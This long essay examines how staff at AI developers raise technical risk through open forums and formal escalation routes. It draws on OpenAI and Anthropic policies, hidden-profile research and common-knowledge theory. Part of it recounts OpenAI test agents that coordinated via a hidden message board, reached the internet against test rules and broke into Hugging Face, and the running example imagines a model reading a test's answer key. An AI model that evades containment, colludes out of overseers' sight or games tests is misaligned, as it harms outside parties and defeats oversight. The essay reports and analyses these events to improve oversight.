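# Open company-wide forums and formal escalation routes for raising technical risk

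## The two kinds of channel and the doubts they carry

Companies that develop advanced AI systems rely on their own staff to find faults before release, because few outsiders see the training runs and test results. An employee who suspects a fault can say so in a channel that most of the company reads, or report it through a written procedure that obliges someone to deal with it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, have both kinds of channel.

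Suppose an engineer at such a company is reading the log of a safety test on a model due for release in nine days. In 3 of 400 runs, the model answered correctly without opening the file with the data needed to answer. The logging software may have dropped a few lines, or the model may have found the answer key on the test machine, in which case its good score means little. She cannot tell which from the log. She could mention it to her manager, post the three runs in a company-wide channel for testing, or file a report with the compliance team. Her choice will largely determine who learns of the runs and whether anyone has to act on them.

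Her doubt is about technical risk, the chance that a system, test or safeguard will fail or cause harm. The term excludes complaints about pay, conduct or company politics, though one event can raise both kinds of concern. If she found that a colleague had deleted the three runs to improve the score, she would have a complaint about conduct as well as a doubt about the test.

An open forum is a channel, question list or meeting in which any employee can post and all or most employees can read. A formal route is a written procedure that takes a concern to a named person or body with a duty to examine it and decide. A private warning, such as a word or an email to a manager or colleague, has neither a forum's audience nor a formal route's duty to reply. It is quick and takes little effort, and a manager who knows the logging software may resolve the matter in a minute. But if the manager forgets,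 the only trace is in an inbox, and a colleague who sees the same oddity a month later won't know that anyone has already raised it.

### From noticing to an answer

Four things have to happen for a doubt to change a decision and for the people who raised it to learn from the outcome. First, someone has to notice the oddity. Second, people have to pool their observations. A colleague in infrastructure may know that the logger drops lines under heavy load, and a colleague testing another model may have seen runs just like these three. Third, a person with authority over the test or the release has to make a decision, even if it is to carry on. Fourth, the people who raised the doubt have to hear what that person decided and why. Without a reply, they cannot tell whether their message was considered and rejected or simply lost, and they cannot correct the decision-maker who misread the log.

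A failure at any step stops the doubt. If each of the four steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 66% of doubts would get through (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A company would gain little from perfecting its reporting form if its staff never compared notes.

Neither channel helps much with noticing problems, which depends on skill and on how much of the data people get to see, although a post about one strange log can prompt others to look at theirs. An open forum is good for pooling information. The engineer can post the runs without knowing who holds the missing fact, and anyone who recognises them can reply. Her post also creates common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. But no reader has to act on it, and fifty readers may each assume that one of the others will. A leader may reply in the thread, where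 everyone who read the concern can also read the response, but the forum itself does not require this.

A formal route is meant to produce a decision and an answer. It assigns the concern to a particular person or team and creates a record that makes neglect easier to prove later. But fewer people see the concern, often only a handful, and they may not include the colleague who knows about the logger. The person who files also has more work to do, because she has to turn three odd runs into a statement that a stranger in compliance can assess.

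### Open channels at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI does almost all its work on Slack, a workplace chat program that sorts messages into channels. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote in a July 2025 blog post, "Everything, and I mean everything, runs on Slack" (quoted in Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*). He said he received about ten emails in his whole time at the company. While he was there, it grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000. Slack was still in wide use in August 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that many people there connect ChatGPT to it (quoted in Willison, 2026).

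A company that works on Slack does not necessarily have an open forum. French-Owen's account, as Gizmodo relays it, includes separate Slack workspaces with layers of permissions, so a post reaches only people with access to the place where it appears. Even they may not read it. In a longer extract in Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*, French-Owen called the messages "incredibly distracting" for anyone disorganised, but workable for people who curate their channels and notifications. Those people leave some channels unread, perhaps including the one where the engineer posts. This is one person's account, from someone who helped build a coding product, and it gives little idea of how doubts about safety in particular were received on Slack.

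In an open letter of October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, former safety staff Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that being able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI" until the company dismissed them the week before. They believed the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes the implied reason for the dismissals. It told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, but it has not disclosed the specifics.

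At Anthropic the best-documented open channels centre on the chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, he holds a biweekly all-hands meeting where he speaks for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on anything from product strategy to geopolitics, and has a Slack channel where he answers employees' questions. His long posts invite equally long replies, and Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly* describes the exchanges as a running archive of the company's internal debate. The hour-long talk is a broadcast, but the questions and replies bring these channels within the definition of an open forum.

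Much of that description comes from Amodei himself, and it concerns the company's direction more than faults in particular tests. The company has also grown since he gave the account in February 2026, from about 2,500 employees to more than 5,000 by late November. A channel in which one executive answers questions gets harder to run as more people can ask them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published in late November, reported former employees' view that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

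### The demand for a procedure, and the policies that exist

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and to create a "verifiably anonymous process" through which staff could take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that troubled them were not yet regulated. The criticism they had in mind could go to regulators and the public, so they were asking for more than an internal forum. But they said employees should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI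 withheld their names.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. According to OpenAI (2026), the hotline, which it calls the Integrity Line, dates from April 2024, two months before the letter. The hotline only partly met the request, because the company's own Compliance team manages it and the signatories had wanted a process that also reached people outside the company.

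The company's Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026 covers much more than the hotline (OpenAI, 2026). It separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which it defines as good-faith concerns that the company's models, products or services could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. It advises staff that such concerns are "often best raised" in normal research, product and launch discussions, because assessing them takes a lot of context. Anyone who finds that uncomfortable or insufficient can escalate to Compliance or use the Integrity Line. Compliance then consults subject experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or it may take the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

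OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The company aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns. Intent can decide which category applies, because the misconduct list includes "intentional violations" of the company's AI safety policies. The timetable therefore covers an employee's suspicion that someone knowingly skipped a required test but not a suspicion that an honestly run test does not work, although the danger to users may be the same.

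Anthropic's published route covers a narrower subject and has a firmer procedure. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, staff can report suspected noncompliance with those rules, by name or anonymously. The recipients they can choose from include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy and also approves decisions under it, and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company commits to investigating promptly, documenting its findings and updating the board every quarter. The scaling policy itself does not commit the company to telling the reporter the outcome.

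Little is public about formal routes elsewhere. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) lists four of six major developers that had not done so in full: Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI. AIWI wrote it when Anthropic released its separate procedure for noncompliance reports. Anthropic's policies on other kinds of misconduct were still private at that date.

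The table sets the channels side by side, using the two published policies for the formal route.

| | Private warning | Open forum | Formal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | The recipient | Everyone with access to the channel | OpenAI: a few people with a need to know. Anthropic: the chosen recipient; the board gets quarterly updates |
| Who must reply | Usually nobody | Nobody | OpenAI: Compliance, once its review ends. Anthropic: the company must investigate, with no stated duty to reply to the reporter |
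| By when | No deadline | No deadline | OpenAI: no deadline for safety concerns. Anthropic: "promptly" |
| What record remains | An email, or nothing | The thread, while the company keeps it | OpenAI: Compliance tracks each concern. Anthropic: the report and the findings |
| What protects the speaker | The recipient's discretion, plus any ban on retaliation | Any ban on retaliation; usually no anonymity | A ban on retaliation and the option of anonymity, at both companies |

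Managers at OpenAI have a written duty to escalate issues promptly, so a private warning to a manager there should be more likely to be passed on than one to a friend on another team. OpenAI's policy also bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which on its face covers a Slack post as well as a report to Compliance. But the same policy lists "mishandling restricted data" as misconduct, so an engineer who raises a concern in good faith could still break the rules by pasting a sensitive log into a channel full of people without clearance.

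At OpenAI, her three runs would count as a safety concern, since the company's own examples include gaps in testing and launch processes, but a review without a deadline might end after the release in nine days. At Anthropic, the noncompliance process would apply only if the test were faulty and put the company in breach of its scaling policy, and she does not yet know whether it is faulty. She might also be able to give feedback on Anthropic's Risk Reports, the assessments of its models' dangers that it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic collects internal feedback on each report and sends it with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they approve it. It also shares the final, unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. Her feedback would carry more weight if she first found out whether the logger drops lines, which someone on another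 team may already know.

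## Pooling scattered evidence in an open forum

A company's employees can together have enough evidence to recognise a danger even when none of them has enough to act on alone. Each person sees one oddity, remembers the many that came to nothing, and reasonably goes back to work. Somebody has to combine the evidence for the danger to be recognised, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much a company loses when nobody does.

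### How four weak signs become a strong one

Suppose 2% of safety tests of a certain kind have a serious fault. Four teams use one such test, and each has noticed something odd about it. A team would notice such an oddity 30% of the time if the test had the fault and 10% of the time if it didn't, so each observation is three times as likely if the fault is real.

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49. One observation triples the odds to 3 to 49, a probability of 3/52, or about 6%. If the four observations are independent, each triples the odds, so together they multiply the odds by 81 (3⁴). The result is odds of 81 to 49, a probability of 81/130, or about 62%.

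If releasing a model after a faulty test would do ten times as much harm as delaying the release to check, a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. Each team is then right to carry on based on its own 6% estimate, even though the combined evidence puts the chance at 62% and the company ought to stop. Private warnings don't solve this, because if each team tells only its own manager, four managers each hear about a 6% risk and may all reasonably let it go.

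The 62% figure depends heavily on the observations being independent. They are independent if, when the test is sound, one team seeing an oddity does not make another team more likely to see one, and the same is true when the test is faulty. If all four teams had read the same log, they would have only one observation, and the chance would still be about 6%.

Even a small chance of a shared cause does a lot of damage. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the logging software has glitched in a way that would show all four teams an oddity, fault or no fault. That sounds negligible. But in a sound test, four separate coincidences have a chance of only 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴), so the glitch is the likelier innocent explanation by a factor of ten. If g is the chance of the glitch, the four observations multiply the odds by

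(g + (1 − g) × 0.3⁴) ÷ (g + (1 − g) × 0.1⁴)

If g is 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 8 instead of 81. If g is 1 in 100, it is less than 2, and the four observations together are weaker evidence than one alone. This is because the glitch is the more likely explanation for their agreement.

| Evidence put together | Chance that the fault is real |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One observation | about 6% |
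| Two, independent | about 16% |
| Three, independent | about 36% |
| Four, independent | about 62% |
| Four, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a shared glitch | about 14% |
| Four, with a 1-in-100 chance of a shared glitch | about 3.5% |

A colleague who can rule out the glitch is therefore very valuable, even if she has never seen the test, because she can raise the chance from 3.5% or 14% back to 62%. She may equally confirm the glitch and save everyone a pointless delay.

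Teams that looked and found nothing also have evidence. With these numbers, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If six more teams had used the test and seen nothing odd, adding their results to the four independent oddities would lower the chance from 62% to about 27%. People rarely post when nothing happens, so a thread full of oddities will tend to exaggerate the danger unless someone also asks for clean results.

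No real company will know its own version of these figures. An engineer can often only guess how likely an oddity would be if nothing were wrong. But whatever the exact numbers, independent weak signs are much stronger evidence together than apart, and their combined strength depends on whether they really are independent.

### What groups leave out when they talk

Putting the four teams in a room may not solve the problem, because people who meet to share what they know tend to discuss what all of them know already. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad.

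In 18 of the groups, every member read everything about all three candidates. In the others, the experimenters divided up the information. Each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and no two members saw the same two. Together, the four students still had enough information to recognise A as the best candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The experimenters told everyone in advance that other members might have information they lacked.

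Of the fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups that had scattered information and reached a decision, only seven (18%) did, and each of those had at least two members who favoured him from the start. Discussion didn't help much and sometimes made matters worse. In the version designed to make B look best at the outset, support for B rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% after it.

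Stasser and Titus explained this partly by the number of people who could bring up each fact. In a group of four, if each person has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to everyone will come up 76% of the time, and a fact known to only one member 30% of the time. In a group of eight, the first figure rises to 94% and the second stays at 30%. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, so an early majority keeps hearing more support for its view.

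A release meeting can easily have the same structure. Everyone there knows the model's good overall score and the launch date, and each person may know of one odd result that nobody else has seen. The comparison is limited because the subjects were students with nothing at stake, and because Stasser and Titus confined their claims to questions of judgement that have no agreed method for finding the right answer. Someone can check whether a logger drops lines, but whether to delay a release because of it is closer to the kind of question they studied.

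Later experiments have repeated the result. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information. They also mentioned far more of the facts that everyone held than of the facts that only one person held, a gap of about two standard deviations.

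The meta-analysis also compared two measures of pooling, the share of the one-person facts that came up at all and the share of the discussion spent on them. Both correlated with better decisions, but the first did so more strongly. Getting each of these facts mentioned once seems to matter more than discussing it at length. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had found something similar in groups of three that had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

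People can hear a fact and still not give it proper weight. Other hidden-profile experiments found that people judge new facts in light of the preference they already hold. The effect was strong enough that almost half of groups would choose wrongly even after sharing every relevant fact.

### Does a written forum escape the problem?

Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that the medium of communication made no difference to how well groups pooled their information or how well they decided. Moving a release meeting to chat will therefore probably not, on its own, bring out the facts that the group would miss in person.

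But the groups in these experiments were small and usually had a single session to agree on an answer. In a company-wide channel, nobody has to wait for a turn to speak, and a colleague who remembers something relevant can add it days later. Readers also don't have to agree on anything, which removes some of the pressure to support whichever answer was popular early on.

Who is in the meeting matters more than any of this. In a hidden-profile experiment, the experimenters give each missing fact to someone in the room, but in a company, the person with the missing fact is often not at the meeting. The infrastructure engineer who knows about the logger has no reason to attend a review of safety tests. The organisers don't know that the logger matters, so they have no reason to invite her, but a forum post can still reach her.

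She still has to read it and realise that she knows something useful. A reader with one small fact about logging software may assume that the testers already know it or that it is too trivial to mention. Threads about familiar problems will also attract more replies than threads about strange ones because more people have something to say about them, which is the reason Stasser and Titus gave. Early votes can draw in later ones, so the fifty upvotes on a worrying post can't be counted as independent observations.

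Some habits seem to bring out facts that only one person knows. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which summarises a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, recommends telling people to recall relevant information before a meeting, because this makes them more likely to mention what only they know. The nearest equivalent in a forum is probably a specific question such as "Has anyone seen this logger lose lines?", which prompts readers to search their memories in a way that "Any thoughts?" does not. The summary also reports that groups share more information when their members disagree, but the evidence on that is mixed. When Stasser and Titus set up groups whose members were split between candidates B and C, those groups found the best candidate no more often than groups that mostly favoured B.

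It also helps if people know one another. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify a suspect from a set of clues. When every member had all the clues, groups of strangers did best. When each member held some clues that nobody else had, groups did best if at least two of the three members already knew one another. Gruenfeld and her colleagues concluded that the strangers had added up their separate opinions, while the acquaintances had pooled their information.

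In a company that grows as fast as OpenAI has, most colleagues are strangers. Paul Leonardi, who studies how organisations use technology, has found that an open channel can partly make up for this. His 2015 field study compared two matched groups of employees at a large financial services firm, only one of which used an internal social network for six months. That group became 31% more accurate about which colleagues knew what, and 88% more accurate about who knew whom. The other group did not improve.

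Leonardi had described the likely mechanism in a 2014 study of such a network, also at a large financial services firm. People who read messages between colleagues can infer what those colleagues know from the content, and whom they know from the names. They can do this without joining the conversation, and they may not need the knowledge until months later. When an engineer has a logging problem, she may remember who solved another one in a thread she once skimmed.

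If that holds at an AI developer, much of a forum's value builds up before anyone has a serious doubt. People learn whom to ask by reading routine questions and bug reports, and they would learn very little from a channel used only for alarms. They also learn only from what they can see, so restricted workspaces like those at OpenAI would reduce this learning. Leonardi measured what employees at a financial firm knew about their colleagues. He did not test whether they found more faults, so it is only a reasonable assumption that knowing whom to ask would help them do so.

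### The warning signs at OpenAI, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. These agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI staff had come across signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in, starting about six weeks earlier.

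According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board where agents could leave each other notes. The team also saw instances of internet access that broke the test's rules.

The next sign came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Sabin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the staff who responded traced it to agents using the message board. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

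On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and the evaluations resumed after its security team made repairs. OpenAI wrote that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the response, although colleagues had known about the board since May.

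*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) dates the agents' break-in at Hugging Face to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July, but the company did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July.

This looks much like a hidden profile. The team in May had seen the agents' messages and the forbidden internet access. The responders in June had traced an alert to the message board. The leaders in July had a service outage. Each of these has a fairly innocent explanation on its own, such as an agent leaving a stray note, a test of hacking skill setting off a security alarm, or a server failing under heavy load. Combined, they suggest that agents which should have been isolated were persistently working together for weeks.

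The danger itself caused all three signs: the agent left notes, reached the internet and overloaded a server. If a harmless glitch could have caused all three, they would have been worth little as separate evidence, but it is hard to think of a glitch that would.

Suppose the team in May had posted in a channel that most technical staff could read: "An agent in one of our runs is leaving notes that other agents can read. We also saw internet access in runs that should have none. Has anyone seen either of these elsewhere?" The post would not have needed to explain how the agents did it. The responders on 27 June might have found it by searching for "message board", and would have known that the behaviour was at least a month old and had appeared in another team's work. On 5 July, someone who had read both threads might have told the leaders about the earlier incidents. The leaders might then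 have kept the evaluations off until they understood what the agents had been saying to one another.

Nobody can know whether any of this would have happened. OpenAI has not disclosed where the May team recorded its observation or whom it told. The team may have posted it in an open channel that the security leaders didn't read, in which case an open post made no difference. A busy reader could also have mistaken the post for an amusing bug.

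The strongest reason for doubt is the decision of 27 June, when the on-call staff knew about the message board and still let the evaluation run. They already had the most alarming fact, so a lack of pooling cannot be the whole explanation. A second sighting from May might have changed their minds, or they might have taken it as proof that the behaviour was normal and harmless, since a month had passed without a disaster. OpenAI's own description of what the leaders missed includes both the message board's existence and its significance. A post can tell readers that the board exists, but they must still judge its significance, and they could all misjudge it.

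OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it released the same day, it wrote that they "could have" done so, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. "Should" implies that someone fell short at the time, whereas "could" allows that every employee acted reasonably on the evidence they had. The four-team calculation shows how that might be true, but it is a poor excuse for the company, which was responsible for bringing the evidence together.

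Outsiders cannot settle the question, because OpenAI limited what they could examine. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, investigated the incident, but Jackson and Ford report that the researchers could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account of the sighting in May.

Speaking up was not enough elsewhere in the company either. Months before the incident, two employees warned top executives by email about weak security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern, and such rules might have helped more in June than any forum would have.

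### Writing a post that others can add to

A useful post makes it easy for a stranger to contribute a fact. It should give the observation, the conditions in which it occurred, what remains unexplained, and who might know more. The engineer from the first section, with her three odd runs out of 400, could write something like this:

> On Tuesday afternoon, in 3 of 400 runs of the file-reading test, the model gave the right answer, but the log doesn't show it opening the data file. All 400 runs used the same machine and model version, with default logging. I don't know whether the logger dropped some lines or the model got the answer another way, and I haven't checked whether the answer key was on that machine. Does anyone on the infrastructure team know if this logger ever loses lines? If you've run this test elsewhere, did you see any runs like these, or none? The run numbers are in the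 test team's folder. I'll add what we find to this post by Friday.

She first describes what she saw and gives her theories later. If she had opened with "The model is cheating on our tests", readers would have started by agreeing or disagreeing, and the hidden-profile experiments suggest that most would then have offered facts that supported their side. Her version gives a colleague who thinks she is worrying about nothing a reason to reply, because that colleague may be able to explain what she saw.

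The total of 400 is as important as the 3, because three odd runs out of four would be an emergency, while three out of a million might not be worth a post. The machine, the model version and the time of day let readers judge whether their own observations are independent of hers. If another team saw the same oddity on the same machine on the same afternoon, the two reports may have one cause, and counting them as separate evidence would repeat the mistake that turned 14% into 62%.

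She admits what she has not checked, which shows readers where they can help and keeps them from assuming she has ruled out the obvious. Posters who want to look competent tend to leave this part out. Her questions are narrow enough to answer in a line. She addresses one to a particular team, which makes it harder for fifty readers to leave the reply to someone else, and in the other she invites people to report that they saw nothing. If she doesn't know which team looks after the logger, she can ask that instead, and the kind of knowledge that Leonardi measured would then save her a day.

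She uses plain, searchable names for the test and the problem so that a colleague who sees the same thing next month can find the thread. She gives run numbers instead of posting the log, which may be restricted. She also promises to report back by Friday. This takes some effort, but without it a reader who finds the thread in March won't know whether the problem was real.

Suppose someone from infrastructure replies that the logger loses lines in about one run in a hundred when the machine is under heavy load. That would produce about four gaps in 400 runs, and the engineer found three. If the machine was busy, she can probably stop worrying about the answer key. She mentioned that the runs took place on Tuesday afternoon, so the colleague can look up the load. If he tells her that the machine was almost idle, heavy load probably doesn't explain the gaps.

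## Making shared worry visible and getting leaders to answer it

The engineer with the three odd runs lacked a fact about a logger, and she may also not know how many of her colleagues distrust the same test. If she thinks she is the only one, she may put her doubt down to inexperience and say nothing. When many people reason this way, a company can have a widespread worry that nobody mentions, and its leaders never have to explain why they are going ahead.

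### Knowing that others know

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the teacher will be late, but each thinks she may be the only one who knows. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but every student now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end. The entry calls the students' state before the remark mutual knowledge and their state after it common knowledge.

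The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Robert Aumann defined it independently in 1976. Aumann's definition is mathematical, but an equivalent version can be put in words without the endless chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows". A fact is common knowledge if something has happened that nobody in the group could miss, and that could not have happened unless the fact were true. An honest remark made aloud in a small classroom is an example of such an event.

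Michael Chwe applied the idea of common knowledge to public events in *Rational Ritual* (2001). De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, cite him for the example of a prominent advertisement for a new online marketplace, which reassures each viewer that other viewers have heard of it too. They contrast this with residents of a block of flats who each see, through a gap in the curtains, someone vandalising the courtyard. Each resident knows about the vandalism but doesn't know that the neighbours do.

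Thousands of people may read a post in a company-wide channel without knowing who else has read it. *Beyond unison*, a paper about people making music together, calls information "publicly available" when everyone present could perceive it, which doesn't mean everyone knows that the others did. A post comes closer to common knowledge when people can see replies and reactions to it, or when a leader reads it out at a meeting.

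Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold a view but each believes that few others do. It can last a long time because people take each other's silence as evidence that they are alone in their view.

### Sixty engineers who say nothing

Suppose 100 engineers are working on a release and 60 of them doubt that it is safe. Each doubter will object only if she expects at least 20 others to object too, because a smaller group would probably annoy the managers and change nothing. But each guesses that only 10 colleagues share her doubt, so all 60 stay quiet, and each takes the silence as a sign that her guess was about right.

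If the managers run a confidential survey and learn that 60 engineers have doubts, they may delay the release, which would make the survey well worth running. If they don't delay it, the engineers will still guess that only 10 have doubts, so none of them will know to ask why the managers overrode the doubts of 60.

In strict logic, even telling every engineer the result wouldn't be enough. Suppose each gets a separate email with the figure and no hint that anyone else has had one. An engineer with doubts now knows that 59 colleagues share them. But as far as she knows, those colleagues still guess the number is 10, and people who guess 10 stay quiet. She therefore expects them to stay quiet, and does the same.

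The company could add a line to the email saying that everyone else has the figure too. If she assumes that her colleagues' emails lack this line, she will conclude that they know the figure but think everyone else still guesses 10. She will then expect them to stay quiet because they expect silence from others, so she will stay quiet too. However many such lines the company adds, she can repeat this reasoning by assuming that her colleagues did not get the latest one.

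It ends when someone announces the figure at a meeting that all 100 attend. Each doubter can then see that she has 59 potential allies and that they can see it too. A single message addressed to everyone has nearly the same effect. In an example from Geurts (2024), a woman called Betty can email two men separately or together to say that she is coming to town. Both men learn that she is coming either way, but only the joint email tells each that the other knows.

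The announcement makes a joint objection possible but doesn't guarantee one. If each doubter expects the others to keep quiet, she has a good reason to do the same, so somebody has to suggest a way of acting together. One method is a list that stays sealed until 21 people have signed it, so that nobody's name appears without at least 20 others. The doubters can also be counted in an anonymous poll that shows everyone the total. This reveals that there are 60 of them without identifying anyone, provided that the engineers trust whoever runs the poll.

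Real engineers also differ in how many colleagues must object before they will. Suppose 10 of the 60 would object alone, 15 would join once 10 had spoken, and the remaining 35 would join once 20 had. The first 10 speak and the 15 follow, making 25, which is enough to bring in everyone else without a survey. But if the middle group has 9 people instead of 15, the objections stop at 19, one short of what the other 41 need. Managers would see 60 objectors in the first case and 19 in the second, although the same number of people doubted the release. A company therefore can't count the people who speak up to learn how many are worried.

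### What people do when the news is public

Few people reason as strictly as these engineers. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested how much publicity matters to people deciding whether to take a risk together. They ran four experiments with a total of 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

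The participants played an online game as a butcher or a baker. Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to make hot dogs with a partner, which paid more if it was a good day and the partner made the same choice. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) gives the payoffs for one version. On a good day, a player earned 1.00 for working alone, 1.10 if both players chose hot dogs, and nothing if only she did.

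All the players learned that it was a good day for hot dogs, but the experimenters varied what each player knew about her partner's knowledge. In the private condition, a messenger told a player the price but could not tell her what her partner knew. In two intermediate conditions, she learned that her partner also knew the price, but some further level of knowledge was still missing. For example, her partner might not know that she knew. In the common-knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the price to the whole market.

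In Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Kyle Thomas said that about 15% of players tried to cooperate when they had private knowledge, about 50% when they had shared knowledge and about 85% when they had common knowledge. Krafft and colleagues point out that the two shared-knowledge conditions produced similar rates, so an extra layer of "he knows that you know" made little difference. Cooperation rose much more when a loudspeaker made the information common knowledge.

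The players did not seem to be calculating carefully. With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 91% sure that her partner will cooperate too (1.00 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.91). If 85% of partners cooperate, the average return is about 0.94, slightly less than the 1.00 from working alone. Changing the payoffs also barely changed behaviour. People seem to treat a public announcement as permission to act together, even when the odds do not quite justify it.

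If the 60 doubters behaved like these players, the way they heard the figure would matter a great deal.

| Who hears that 60 engineers have doubts | Objectors if everyone reasons strictly | Objectors at the rates in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Managers only | 0 | about 9 |
| Every engineer, by separate email | 0 | about 30 |
| Every engineer, at one meeting | anything from 0 to 60, depending on what they expect of one another | about 51 |

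The 9 would have fewer than the 20 allies they wanted and might regret speaking up. The 30 would have enough, so separate emails might work even though theory predicts they would fail. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the players were strangers in a game with small stakes, while an engineer who objects to a release may be risking her career.

There is also evidence that people are too quick to assume that others will join them. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) had 802 participants play a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. The colleagues want to meet for coffee in the canteen, but only if both arrive before 9:00, and anyone who goes there alone is heavily penalized. Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go straight to the office, because her colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should do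 the same, because her colleague may arrive at 8:50 and go straight to the office. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time. The participants kept trying to meet for coffee despite repeated losses.

An engineer can make the same mistake. After a few sympathetic conversations over lunch, she may speak up at a meeting believing that half the room agrees with her, and find that she is alone. A public count would correct her error, and also that of the 60 who wrongly thought few others agreed with them.

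Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people recognise common knowledge best when they can see one another watching. In one, 57 participants watched cartoons of two security guards who saw someone spill coffee. When the guards stood in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that each guard knew that the other knew, and so on without limit, compared with 17.5% when bookshelves hid the guards from each other. By that standard, a live meeting or a poll with a visible total should do more to make a worry common knowledge than a post that people read at different times.

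### Answering where everyone can check the answer

Once a worry is visible, people will expect someone in charge to respond to it. A leader's answer is public if everyone who could read the concern can also read the reply. Many technology companies collect questions from staff before a company-wide meeting and let staff vote for the ones they most want answered. Voting takes less courage than asking a question, and if everyone can see the ranking, an employee whose question is at the top knows that many colleagues want the same answer.

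Suppose the top question before the release is whether the file-reading test can be trusted. The head of testing replies that his team has rerun it and found nothing wrong. That would probably settle the matter in a private meeting with a busy executive. But if 100 engineers can see the reply, one of them may know that the rerun used the same machine and logging software, and she can say so under it. The executive who reads the exchange then has a better idea of how much to trust the rerun.

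A public answer also commits the person who gives it. If the head of testing writes that the release will wait for a clean run on a second machine, everyone can quote him later. This can do harm when he is wrong, because a leader who has defended a release in front of the whole company may be embarrassed to change his mind. Changing it is easier if he says at the outset what would persuade him, such as a single unexplained result on the second machine. If he doesn't know the answer, he can say so and promise one by Thursday, which is better than improvising a reason that he must then defend.

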